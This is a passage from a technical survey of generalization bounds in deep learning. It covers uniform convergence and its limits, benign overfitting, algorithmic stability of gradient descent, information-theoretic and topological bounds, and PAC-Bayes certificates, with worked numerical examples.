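1. Choose any collection of typical training sets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/4.
2. Flipping the noise does not change the probability of a training set. So a random training set and its flipped version both belong to the collection with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least one half.
3. The classifier learned from a random training set almost always has a test error below some small ε and misclassifies the whole flipped set. There must therefore be a training set S for which all of these things are true.
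4. The class contains the classifier learned from S, and the bound must hold on the flipped set because it is typical. On that set, the classifier's error is 1, while its test error is at most ε. The two differ by at least 1 − ε, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

A uniform convergence bound cannot exclude the flipped sets as unlucky, because nearly every training set has one and the bound can leave out only a share δ of sets. A standard norm-based bound fails here too. The weight vector has a length of about 6√n, the inputs have a length of about 5.7, and the margins are about 36. The Rademacher complexity term is then (6√n · 5.7)/(36√n), or about 0.94 before the theorem doubles it, however large n is.

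Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network. They again used two classes on concentric spheres, this time in 1,000 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on about 4,000 to 65,000 points. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The resulting set has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. The decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere, while around random new points it mostly stayed between the spheres.

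They conjecture that training in general finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small fluctuations near the training points. The large-scale simplicity would make the boundaries generalize, while the fluctuations would prevent uniform convergence from explaining why.

This result does not prove that uniform convergence cannot explain generalization in deep learning, and the paper's title says only that it "may be unable" to. The proofs cover the linear classifier and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer. The evidence for the ReLU network is experimental, and the extension to deep networks in general is a conjecture. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training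 error and test error can differ in either direction.

### An error in the harmless direction

To guarantee low test error, a bound only has to limit how far the test error exceeds the training error. In the linear example, the large difference goes the other way, because the classifier does much worse on the flipped set than on new data. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that uniform convergence only needs to show that bad models are unlikely to do well on the training data. The linear example is not evidence that uniform convergence fails to do this, because the classifier is a good one.

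*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that the same argument could never rule out one-sided bounds. If a learner nearly always achieves a low test error, one can define the class as the models it learns from the training sets on which it succeeds. Every model in this class has a low test error, so its test error cannot exceed its training error by much. This bound is tight but circular, because defining the class requires knowing that the learner generalizes.

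The theorem still matters for the bounds that researchers use, because the proofs of those bounds, such as the ghost-sample proof for Rademacher complexity, limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. If a class has a gap near 1 in the harmless direction, where training error exceeds test error, twice its Rademacher complexity must also be near 1, and the bound on the test error becomes vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated in one direction only, have the same limitation in their examples.

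### Bounding a nearby classifier

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned classifier may not belong to any class with a good two-sided bound. They propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a different classifier that behaves almost the same but depends less on the details of the training set. If h is the learned classifier and Q the surrogate, then

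gap of h = (test error of h − test error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h)

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. The other two need separate arguments.

Their example uses strings of bits as inputs. The label records whether at most half of the bits are 1, so flipping every bit changes the label unless exactly half are 1. The learned classifier is correct everywhere except on the opposites of its training inputs. With strings of 40 bits and 1,000 training examples, its test error is at most about one in a billion. But the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the training set, and the classifier gets nearly all of it wrong, so the two-sided bound is close to 1.

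The surrogate replaces the first 20 bits of each training input with random bits, redrawn for every classification. Its average test error is the same as the original classifier's, and its training error is still tiny. Its error on the set of opposites falls from 1 to about one in a million, because the random bits rarely recreate a training input. The resulting bound on the original classifier's generalization gap is 0.7%, and replacing 30 bits lowers it to about 5 in a million.

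The surrogate must keep some information about the training set. If it kept none, it would be an average over all the classifiers that training could return, and its expected training error would equal the expected test error of the learned classifier, which is the unknown quantity the bound is meant to limit.

### Benign overfitting

Researchers had the same dispute over linear regression, where they can calculate the true error and compare it with the bounds. A model can fit noisy training labels exactly and still predict new data nearly as well as possible. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

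Zhou and colleagues study a version in which only a few features of the input affect the label and the rest are junk. Suppose there are n = 10,000 examples, one useful feature with variance 1, and 100 million junk features whose variances add up to λ = 100. Gradient descent from zero again finds the shortest weight vector that fits the training labels exactly. On the training inputs, its tiny weights on the junk features reproduce the noise in each label. The junk features of a new input are almost unrelated to those of any training input, so the memorised noise has almost no effect on predictions. The predictions are therefore nearly the same as those of ridge regression on the useful feature with a penalty of λ, which here shrinks its weight by about 1%.

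In 2019, Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler gave general conditions for this behaviour, which Negrea and colleagues restate. The inputs must have large variance in only a few directions compared with n, the remaining variance must be spread over far more than n directions, and the total variance must not be too large. The example has one strong direction and 100 million weak ones.

Negrea and colleagues explain this with another surrogate, the shortest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. Nobody could compute it in practice without the noise-free labels, but it is enough for the proof. Under the 2019 conditions, the surrogate's gap shrinks to zero, and the learned vector's test loss approaches the surrogate's.

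Zhou and colleagues ask whether uniform convergence can work without a surrogate. They use squared error as the loss, so the lowest possible test loss is σ², the variance of the label noise. The training loss is zero, so a bound that explains the result has to approach σ² as n grows.

A norm ball cannot do this. The squared length of the learned vector is about σ²n/λ, which is 100σ² in the example. The variances measured on the sample differ from the true ones by about √(λ/n), or 0.1. The largest gap over the ball is therefore of order 100σ² · 0.1 = 10σ², and it keeps growing with n. Restricting the class to vectors that training would find does not help a two-sided bound either. Zhou and colleagues flip the signs of the junk features, as Nagarajan and Kolter flipped the noise. If there is no useful feature, the vector learned from the flipped data predicts −y for an original training example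 with label y, so its average squared error on the original training set is 4σ². Its error on new data is σ², so the gap is 3σ². They prove that the gap is at least this large for many interpolation methods, even when there are useful features.

Uniform convergence works if we consider only the vectors in the ball that fit the training data exactly. This class depends on the sample, but it is a standard choice in learning theory for problems without noise. For vectors at most α times as long as the shortest one, the worst test loss approaches α²σ². In the limit, the shortest vector therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and a vector 10% longer has a loss at most 21% higher. In this problem, a small norm guarantees a low test loss only when combined with a perfect fit, and a perfect fit alone is not enough either.

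The constant in such a bound has to be exactly right. Multiplying the squared length of the learned vector, σ²n/λ, by the average squared length of an input, about λ, and dividing by n gives σ², so with an extra factor of 2 the bound would never fall below 2σ². Zhou and colleagues mention that the best earlier result of this type had a factor of 200,000·(log n)³.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, removed the special structure of the junk features. For inputs with any normal distribution, they prove that every vector that fits the training data and has length at most B has a test loss of at most

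(1 + a correction that shrinks with n) · B² · T / n

where T is the total variance of the input. They also bound the length of the shortest such vector by about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector. Combining the two gives approximately

(σ + ‖w*‖·√(T/n))²

which approaches σ² if T grows more slowly than n. In the example, with σ and ‖w*‖ both equal to 1, this is 1.1² = 1.21. The actual test loss is less than 1% above the minimum of 1, so the bound has the right limit but is still loose at this sample size. The correction is also large for small samples. The proof gives a constant of at most 66, and with that value the correction could double the bound at 13,000 examples and 95% confidence.

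These results show that uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting in at least one family of problems. A bound of this type also covers solutions other than the shortest vector, which Koehler and colleagues point out practical training may not find. They add that the surrogate argument of Negrea and colleagues does not identify a low norm as the reason for good generalization. But the results cover only linear models with normally distributed inputs. Koehler and colleagues leave other distributions open, and Zhou and colleagues suggest only that the general approach might carry over to other models.

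### Limits on what a bound can infer

Bartlett and Long consider bounds that depend only on the learned weight vector, the number of examples n and the confidence level. They prove that any such bound, however it is derived, must sometimes stay above a constant for linear regression with the shortest interpolating vector, even though that vector's loss above the minimum falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

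Their proof compares two distributions. In the benign case, inputs never repeat and overfitting does little harm. In the other, inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the training set. Test inputs from this list often coincide with training inputs, and the model then returns the noisy label it memorised, so its loss stays well above the minimum. Merging repeated inputs in a training set from the finite list, and averaging their labels, does not change the shortest vector. The merged set has the same distribution as a slightly smaller training set from the benign case. A bound that depends only on the vector and n must therefore be large for both distributions. Because the two training sets differ in size, the proof assumes that the bound does not rise sharply with a little more data.

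Koehler and colleagues reply that their own bounds use the training loss, which the bounds covered by Bartlett and Long's result cannot do. The training loss would reveal the difference here, because it cannot be zero if the same input appears twice with different labels. No function can fit both.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies bounds that divide some quantity G by a power of the margin, γᵖ, as norm-based bounds for deep networks do. It proves that in a high-dimensional linear problem, such a bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability close to one half, even for the maximum-margin classifier, which generalizes. A classifier with half that margin may fail badly, so its bound has to be large. Halving the margin multiplies the bound by only 2ᵖ, so the bound for the maximum-margin classifier cannot be small.

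The most general result is by Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the test error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. They prove that when the hypothesis class is rich enough compared with the number of training examples n, no bound computed from the training set, the learned function and the class can be uniformly tight.

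The argument is simple. Take a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and suppose the training set contains at most half of them. An algorithm returns a function h that fits the training labels perfectly. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The true labels agree with h everywhere, and the algorithm returns h whenever it fits the data. The test error is 0.
- The true labels of the unseen inputs are unrelated to h, and the algorithm picked h at random from the functions that fit. It is then wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so the test error is at least about 1/4.

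The training set and h are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these gives the same number for both. That number must be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of the cases. Gastpar and colleagues show that this happens for about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that they consider.

Knowing the learning algorithm does not always help in estimating its test error. Gastpar and colleagues study a task with 11 labels in which every wrong function has an error of 10/11, or about 0.91. A learner that favours some functions does very well when the true function is one of them, but its training data can look the same when the true function is not, and its error is then 0.91. For such learners, any estimate of the test error is off by at least 0.45 with a probability above 0.4. By comparison, picking 0 or 0.91 at random would be that far off half the time.

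These results concern tightness across all distributions, including ones in which the labels have no connection to the inputs. A bound could fail to be tight across all of them and still be tight for photographs with their true labels. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may interpret their results differently or not regard uniform tightness as important. They advise anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models to state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for.

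### Whether the theory needs replacing

Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), argues that benign overfitting and the success of overparameterised networks fit into older theory. In Wilson's view, a learner can generalize with a very large hypothesis class if it also has a soft preference for simpler functions, choosing complicated ones only when the data require them.

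A small change to the union bound expresses this idea. Before seeing the data, give each function h a share P(h) of the total probability, with larger shares for simpler functions. Let the guarantee for h fail with probability at most δ·P(h), instead of dividing δ equally. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

gap ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The complexity term now depends on the individual function instead of the class. For example, let P(h) be 2 to the power −b for a function that a fixed code describes in b bits. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a function with a 10,000-bit description has a gap of at most 0.26, however many other functions the class contains.

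This resolves the puzzle of the random labels. There are 10 to the power 50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images, so describing a function that reproduces a random labelling almost always takes at least 166,000 bits. This gives a bound of at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be when the true gap is 90 percentage points. A function learned from the true labels may have a much shorter description, and so a much smaller bound, even with the same architecture, optimiser and number of examples.

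The soft preference does not avoid Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, which they note also holds for bounds that give each function its own value. In their linear example, the classifier generalizes well but has no short description, because it stores a sum of noise vectors in a million weights. Wilson's account therefore works for a real network only to the extent that the network is simple, which one has to measure.

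Others think bounds are the wrong tool. Zhou and colleagues quote Mikhail Belkin, who said in a 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds with constants tight enough to explain how interpolating models learn, "and no reason they should exist". The history of benign overfitting gives this view some support. Researchers first derived the test loss of the shortest interpolating vector directly, mostly with random matrix theory, and only later proved matching results using uniform convergence. On this view, theorists should try to predict how a particular training method behaves on typical data rather than seek guarantees for the worst member of a class.

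Defenders of bounds reply that a correct calculation for one method does not show which of its properties matter. Zhou and colleagues' result for longer vectors does show this, because it gives the way the loss rises with the norm. Gastpar and colleagues make the related point that measuring error on held-out data gives an accurate number but little insight into why an algorithm generalizes.

The two views are closer on the question that matters most to an engineer, which is why gradient descent finds a simple function among the many that fit the data equally well. A bound based on description length can explain why a simple function generalizes once training has found it, but not why training finds it, which depends on the optimiser.

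## Bounds that follow the training algorithm

Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound computed only from the training set, the learned function and the function class can be tight for every learner on every task. One response is to make the bound depend on the training algorithm as well. Such a bound changes with choices like the step size or the number of passes over the data, so an engineer may be able to lower it without collecting more examples.

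### Replacing one training example

Train a model on n examples, replace one of them, and train again. If the two models have almost the same loss on every input, no single example had much influence. Uniform stability, a notion from Bousquet and Elisseeff, makes this precise. A training algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every example z,

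average of [ loss of A(S) on z − loss of A(S′) on z ] ≤ ε

The average is over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it draws the examples.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, show that if replacing one training example changes an algorithm's expected loss on any example by at most ε, then the average gap between its test and training loss is also at most ε. The proof replaces one training example with a fresh one and compares the models trained on the original and altered sets. The first model was not trained on the fresh example, so its loss there is, on average, the test loss. The second model was trained on it, so its loss there is, on average, the training loss. The two training sets differ in one example, so these average losses differ by at most ε. The proof needs no hypothesis class and no union bound.

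### Gradient descent on a convex loss

Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using one randomly drawn example at a time. Hardt and colleagues bound its stability under three assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the weights, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl.
- It is L-Lipschitz, so moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss by at most L·r.
- It is β-smooth, so moving the weights by r changes the gradient by at most β·r.

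Every step size must also be at most 2/β. Suppose two runs start from the same weights and draw the same positions in the same order, but their training sets differ in one position.

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both sets contain. Both runs then take a gradient step on the same convex function, which cannot move them further apart.
2. With probability 1/n, the step uses the position where the sets differ. Each run moves by at most the step size η times L, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL.
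3. The average growth per step is therefore at most 2ηL/n. After T steps, the average distance is at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes.
4. A distance r changes the loss by at most L·r, which gives

average gap ≤ (2L²/n) · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

The number of weights does not appear, but the length of training does.

### Ten passes over the data

Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss, satisfies the assumptions with L = 1 and β = 1/4 if every input has length 1. With a step size of 0.01 and ten passes over n training examples, one example at a time, training takes 10n steps and the step sizes add up to 0.1n. The bound is then (2/n)·0.1n = 0.2 for any n, because a larger training set makes each example less influential but ten passes over it take proportionally more steps.

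| Training choice | Bound, n = 50,000 | Bound, n = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passes, step size 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One pass, step size 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ten passes, step size 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 500,000 steps, step size 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Ten passes, averaging the weights over the run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten passes, weight decay of 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

More data lowers the bound in the fourth row only because the number of steps stays fixed, so training makes one pass over the data instead of ten. The last row uses a separate theorem for training with weight decay, which makes the bowl-shaped loss curve upwards by at least γ everywhere. Each step on a shared example then pulls the two runs together. If the algorithm also keeps the weights within a fixed ball, the bound becomes 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts.

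These numbers are bounds on the gap in the loss, not in the error rate. A misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so a loss gap of 0.2 could raise the bound on the error rate by up to 29 percentage points.

Cutting the step size to zero would make the bound zero, but the model would learn nothing. Hardt and colleagues therefore add the optimisation error, meaning how far the training loss remains above its minimum. A classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin limits this error, for weights averaged over the run, to D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. With D = L = 1 and ten passes, the total is

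1/(20ηn) + η/2 + 10η

For 50,000 examples, the best step size is about 0.0003 and the total is 0.0065. Both shrink as 1/√n, so for a convex problem with four times as much data and the same number of passes, the formula gives a step size half as large.

### Deep networks are not convex

In a deep network, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + ηβ. With β = 10 and a constant step size η = 0.01, the factor is 1.1 per step, which compounds to about 5·10²⁰ over 500 steps, one hundredth of a pass through 50,000 examples.

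Hardt and colleagues avoid this growth with two observations. The runs are identical until they first draw the differing example, which usually takes a long time, and by then the step sizes may have shrunk. If the step size at step t is at most c/t, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most

(1 + 1/(βc)) / (n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1))

With β = 10, c = 0.1, L = 1, and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.013. But such a schedule barely trains the network, because the weights can move no further than L times the sum of the step sizes. That sum is about 1.4 over the whole run, compared with 5,000 for a constant step size of 0.01.

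For a fixed number of passes over the data, the bound falls as n^(−1/(βc+1)). The rate is 1/√n when βc = 1, but when βc = 9, ten times as much data lowers the bound by only about a fifth.

Evaluating the formula requires values of L and β that hold at all weights training might reach. A deep network with no limits on its weights has no such finite values, because the product of its weight matrices can grow indefinitely. The formula still suggests changes to training, and Hardt and colleagues show how several common techniques affect it. Weight decay at rate μ replaces β with β − μ, dropout reduces the effective L, and gradient clipping (capping the length of each gradient) limits L directly. Training for fewer steps also lowers the bound.

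Zhang and colleagues' random-label objection also applies to stability bounds, because the stability constant ε has to hold for every possible training set. If a network can memorise random labels, its ε is large even when it is trained on true labels. A useful stability bound for such a network has to use stability measured on data like the real data.

### The region that gradient descent can reach

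Gradient descent often stays close to a wide network's starting weights, so a Rademacher bound can be limited to networks near those weights. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for two-class classifiers trained on the whole training set at every step.

The main assumption concerns the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to all its weights, computed at each training input. Some linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 must separate the two classes with a margin of at least γ when it takes these gradients as inputs.

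1. Near the starting weights, the network's output is almost linear in its weights, so its loss is almost convex.
2. Moving from the starting weights in the separating direction, by a distance of about 2·ln T/γ, gives a reference network that fits the training data well.
3. Because the loss is almost convex, gradient descent stays within a ball around this reference network. Ignoring logarithms, its radius is of order 1/γ.
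4. The Rademacher complexity of the networks in the ball is of order 1/√n. The usual theorem would add this complexity to the training loss. A sharper theorem for smooth losses multiplies it by the square root of the training loss, then adds its square. Since the training loss is close to zero, mainly the square remains, and it is of order 1/n.

For a network with d layers, the test loss averaged over the training run is then at most of order

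d⁶ · (ln T)² / (γ²n)

Doubling the amount of data halves this bound. The bound can also differ between datasets, because γ depends on the labels. An engineer could in principle calculate γ before training.

The theorem is far from applying to a real network. It requires a width of at least order n³d¹⁶/γ⁸, multiplied by the number of input coordinates and some logarithms. With 50,000 examples, five layers and γ = 1, the first factor alone is about 2·10²⁵ units per layer. Even for a network that wide, the bound would be about 50 before its unstated constants, which is too large to be useful. This is because d⁶/n is 0.31 and (ln T)² is about 160 for the roughly 310,000 steps that the theorem's step size implies.

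Li and colleagues tested the predicted scaling with two-layer networks of 128 units, on a small problem where the label depends on two input coordinates and the others are noise. The theory predicts a test loss of order k²/n for k coordinates, and the measured test error was about 0.15·k²/n. These networks were far narrower than the theory requires, since n³ is 262,144 with only 64 examples, but the predicted scaling still held on this problem. The theorem recommends a step size of at most 4/(5d) and a number of steps proportional to n. That would be a fixed number of passes over the data if each step used one example, but the theorem covers full-batch training, where each step is a full pass and the number of passes therefore grows with n.

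### Noisy training

Another approach bounds the gap using how much information the trained weights contain about the training examples. The mutual information I between the training set and the weights measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With n training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most √(I/(2n)). A learner that ignores its data has I = 0, so its average gap is zero.

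Adding random noise to every update limits the information. Suppose that each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each step, and that the gradients have length at most L. The data can shift an update by at most ηL, and the noise partly hides this shift, so one update reveals at most η²L²/(2σ²). Adding this up over T updates gives

average gap ≤ (ηL / (2σ)) · √(T/n)

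With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes, one example at a time, the bound is 0.016/σ. As with stability, n cancels out. A bound of 0.1 requires σ = 0.16. In a network with a million weights, the noise added at each step would then have a length of about 160, compared with at most 0.01 for the gradient step. Even a bound of 1 would require noise about 1,600 times as long as the step. Adding noise, shortening training or shrinking the steps lowers the bound, but that much noise would overwhelm the learning.

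Training with this kind of noise is a discrete version of Langevin dynamics, a model of random motion from physics. According to Leroux and colleagues, researchers can bound the information analytically for continuous Langevin dynamics, but have no usable bound for ordinary SGD or Adam on deep networks. Without added noise, the examples and the batch order determine the weights exactly, and the information can be infinite.

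### The path of the weights

Some researchers instead bound the largest gap over all the weight vectors that a training run visits after it has roughly converged. As Leroux and colleagues point out, nearly all of these bounds have the form

largest gap on the path ≤ √( (complexity of the path + information term + ln(1/δ)) / n )

up to constants. The information term allows for the fact that the path depends on the data.

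The first versions measured complexity by fractal dimension, which describes how quickly the number of balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a rough path can have a dimension between 1 and the number of weights. This measure works for an idealised run with infinitely many steps, but a real run visits finitely many points, and a finite set always has dimension 0.

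Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the dimension with quantities that make sense for finite sets. One is the lifetime sum, which in its simplest version is the total branch length of the shortest tree connecting all the visited weight vectors. Another, positive magnitude, roughly counts how many visited points are distinct at a chosen scale. Both are low for a run that stays in tight clusters.

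Andreeva and colleagues started from trained networks and continued training for 5,000 steps, using 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the lifetime sum had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured generalisation gap, compared with 0.61 for an earlier fractal dimension. For GraphSAGE, a network that processes graphs, the correlations were 0.77 and −0.35. These results define the distance between two weight vectors by how differently they perform on the training examples. With the ordinary distance between weights, the transformer's lifetime sum usually moved in the opposite direction to the gap as batch size changed, with a correlation of −0.31. Andreeva and colleagues write that their bounds cannot be fully computed, because they know of no way to evaluate the information term.

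Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, remove that term by assuming stability for the whole path. Suppose that J training examples change. For any weight vector on the old path, the new path must contain one whose loss on every example differs by at most β·J on average, where β is now a stability parameter. They prove that, for any J that divides n,

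average of the largest gap ≤ 2·(Rademacher complexity of the path on J examples) + 2Jβ

A larger J lowers the first term and raises the second. If the path is a single point, J = 1 gives a stability bound. If the set of weights is fixed in advance, β is 0 and J = n gives the classical Rademacher bound. For a path with T points and a loss that counts mistakes, the complexity is at most √(2·ln T/J).

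They evaluated this version on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 and on GraphSAGE trained on a graph version of MNIST. The table shows the results for a batch size of 64, in percentage points of error.

| Network | Learning rate | Largest measured gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.0001 | 10.2 | 104.4 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00001 | 7.2 | 68.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.0001 | 5.5 | 75.6 |
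| GraphSAGE | 0.00001 | 4.6 | 47.8 |

Most of each bound comes from the complexity term, which counts steps. For the last row, T = 500, β = 0.000064 and J = 250 give 0.446 for the complexity term and 0.032 for the stability term. The bounds are 8 to 15 times larger than the measured gaps, but six of the eight settings tested gave a bound below 100%.

These values are estimates, not guarantees, because the bound requires the worst change in loss over all possible inputs, and Tuci and colleagues measured the change on only 500 held-out examples after replacing 50 training examples and retraining. They acknowledge that this makes the estimate of β optimistic. The bound also covers only 500 further training steps from a converged network. Anyone with 500 held-out examples can use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the error of one finished network to within about six percentage points, without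 retraining it.

The bound was a better guide to learning rate than to batch size. The lower learning rate gave both a smaller bound and a smaller gap in all four comparisons. Doubling the batch size raised the bound slightly every time, but the gap rose in two cases and fell in two, mostly by amounts close to the random variation. The topological versions of the bound shrink slowly with more data. If β falls as 1/n, they fall roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as much data.

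With a large learning rate η, the weights may never settle at a point. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, an update multiplies a small displacement by |1 − ηh|, so the displacement grows when h exceeds 2/η. Training often hovers around this threshold, called the edge of stability. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies the set of weights that such a run keeps moving through. Expansion in some directions and contraction in others can give this set a lower dimension than the number of weights. The paper bounds the largest generalization gap on the set using a "sharpness dimension", which depends on the curvature in every direction, not only the sharpest, and computes this dimension for fully connected networks and transformers, including GPT-2.

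### Signal and reservoir

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) follow the network's outputs instead of its weights. They divide the possible changes to the training outputs into a signal channel, where training reduced the loss, and a reservoir, where it did not. They prove that errors left in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction.

Suppose a training set contains the same image twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 0. The network must give both copies the same output, so under squared loss that output settles at 0.5. The remaining errors, +0.5 and −0.5, produce equal and opposite gradients that cancel, so the disagreement between the labels never changes the weights or the predictions.

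This cannot by itself explain how a network generalizes after fitting every wrong label. Such a network has no training error left, so the reservoir is empty and all the noise has gone into the signal channel. For noise in that channel, the theory relies on the randomness of small batches. In a direction that carries real signal, the average gradient pushes the same way at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Random fluctuations partly cancel and grow only as the square root of training time. A finite training set also leaves a steady push towards its own noise, of order 1/√n. This last estimate assumes stability, meaning that replacing two examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by order 1/n.

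For squared loss, Litman and Guo also prove that the change in the test outputs is an exact linear function of the change in the training outputs over the same run. In their experiment, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. Unlike the analysis of Li and colleagues, this result does not require the network to stay close to its starting point. The kernel that describes how the weights affect the outputs drifted by up to 4.8 times its initial size. However, computing the linear function requires tracking the network's derivatives throughout training, including those on the test inputs. The main results are identities and growth rates, so they give no numerical bound on the error rate to compare with the trivial bound of 1.

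The practical result is a change to the Adam optimiser. Leave one example out of a batch, and ask whether the update from the others would reduce its loss. Averaged over the batch, the answer for each weight depends on the mean μ and variance σ² of its gradient across the b examples. The rule updates a weight only if

μ² > σ² / (b − 1)

For a batch of 65, the mean must exceed one eighth of the standard deviation. The calculation assumes that each batch is independent of the earlier training, which is no longer true once training reuses examples.

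Litman and Guo tested the rule on tasks where ordinary training tends to memorise. With it, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay). They also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion weights on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between pairs of answers, after reversing 30% of the preferences. The accuracy of its preferences rose from 0.566 to 0.641. These tasks favour a method that filters noisy gradients, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary training on clean data.

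### One update at a time

*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das et al., November 2026) applies Rademacher complexity to the optimiser's possible updates instead of the network's possible functions. For fixed current weights, it considers every update that the optimiser could make from the next batch. Each example's gradient differs from the average gradient by some noise. The directional Rademacher complexity R measures how well the best-matching update lines up with the batch average of these differences after each is given a random sign. SGD and Adam can have different values of R at the same weights because they turn the same gradient into different updates.

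With probability at least 1 − δ, the error that sampling a batch of B examples causes along any of these updates is at most

e = 2R + M·√( 2·ln(1/δ) / B )

where M is the largest effect of one example's noise along any update. A second theorem turns this into a guaranteed reduction in the loss. Let a be the least alignment between the batch gradient and its update, and let C limit the effect of curvature. If a exceeds e, the best step size is (a − e)/C, and it reduces the loss by at least

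(a − e)² / (2C)

With a = 1, e = 0.4 and C = 10, the step size is 0.06 and the loss falls by at least 0.018. A batch four times larger would roughly halve e and raise the guaranteed reduction to 0.032, but the smaller batch guarantees more than twice as much reduction per example. The theorem can therefore help practitioners choose a batch size, step size or optimiser if they can estimate the gradient noise and the curvature.

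The theorem's guarantee covers a single update, and it applies to the loss on new data only if the update uses fresh examples. When the batches come from a fixed training set, as in ordinary training, it guarantees a reduction in the training loss, which a network can also achieve by memorising. The theorem therefore does not bound the generalization gap of the trained network.

Rana and colleagues first compared SGD and Adam on a network with three weights and four possible data points, where they could calculate everything exactly. In all six settings, the optimiser with the lower complexity late in training also had the lower loss. But they had chosen these settings partly because the two rankings had agreed in preliminary runs.

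Rana and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights, by training about 16 million added weights and keeping the original ones fixed. Every ten steps, their method estimated how much an SGD update and an Adam update would each reduce the loss on 32 text sequences. It subtracted a penalty based on Rademacher complexity and used the optimiser with the higher score. After 100 updates, the loss was 1.087 with this method, 1.167 with Adam and 1.294 with SGD. Each choice required at least 256 extra evaluations of a sequence. The score is a heuristic that omits the theorem's confidence correction, and Rana and colleagues state that the experiment establishes no guarantee for new data.

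## Bounds that training can minimise

Engineers can also train a network to minimise the bound. In a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the complexity term measures how far training has moved the network from a starting point chosen before anyone saw the data. Gradient descent can lower this term together with the training error for a fixed number of examples n.

### A prior and a posterior

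PAC-Bayes theory works with probability distributions over networks instead of single networks. Before seeing the data, someone fixes a distribution P, called the prior. After training, they choose a second distribution Q, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. Q acts as a classifier that draws a fresh set of weights for every input and answers with the resulting network. Its training and test errors are averages over these draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

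test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trace this form to a 1999 theorem by McAllester. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. It is the average, over networks drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each network is under Q than under P. It is measured in nats, is zero if Q equals P, and grows as training concentrates Q on networks that were improbable under P.

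With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 5,000 nats gives a complexity term of 0.22. If training reduces the divergence to 500 nats, the term falls to 0.07. Reaching 0.07 with the divergence at 5,000 would take about 490,000 examples. The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so it remains valid for a posterior chosen to minimise it.

The usual choice for both distributions is a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight. If the prior for a weight has mean m₀ and variance v₀, and the posterior has mean m₁ and variance v₁, the weight adds

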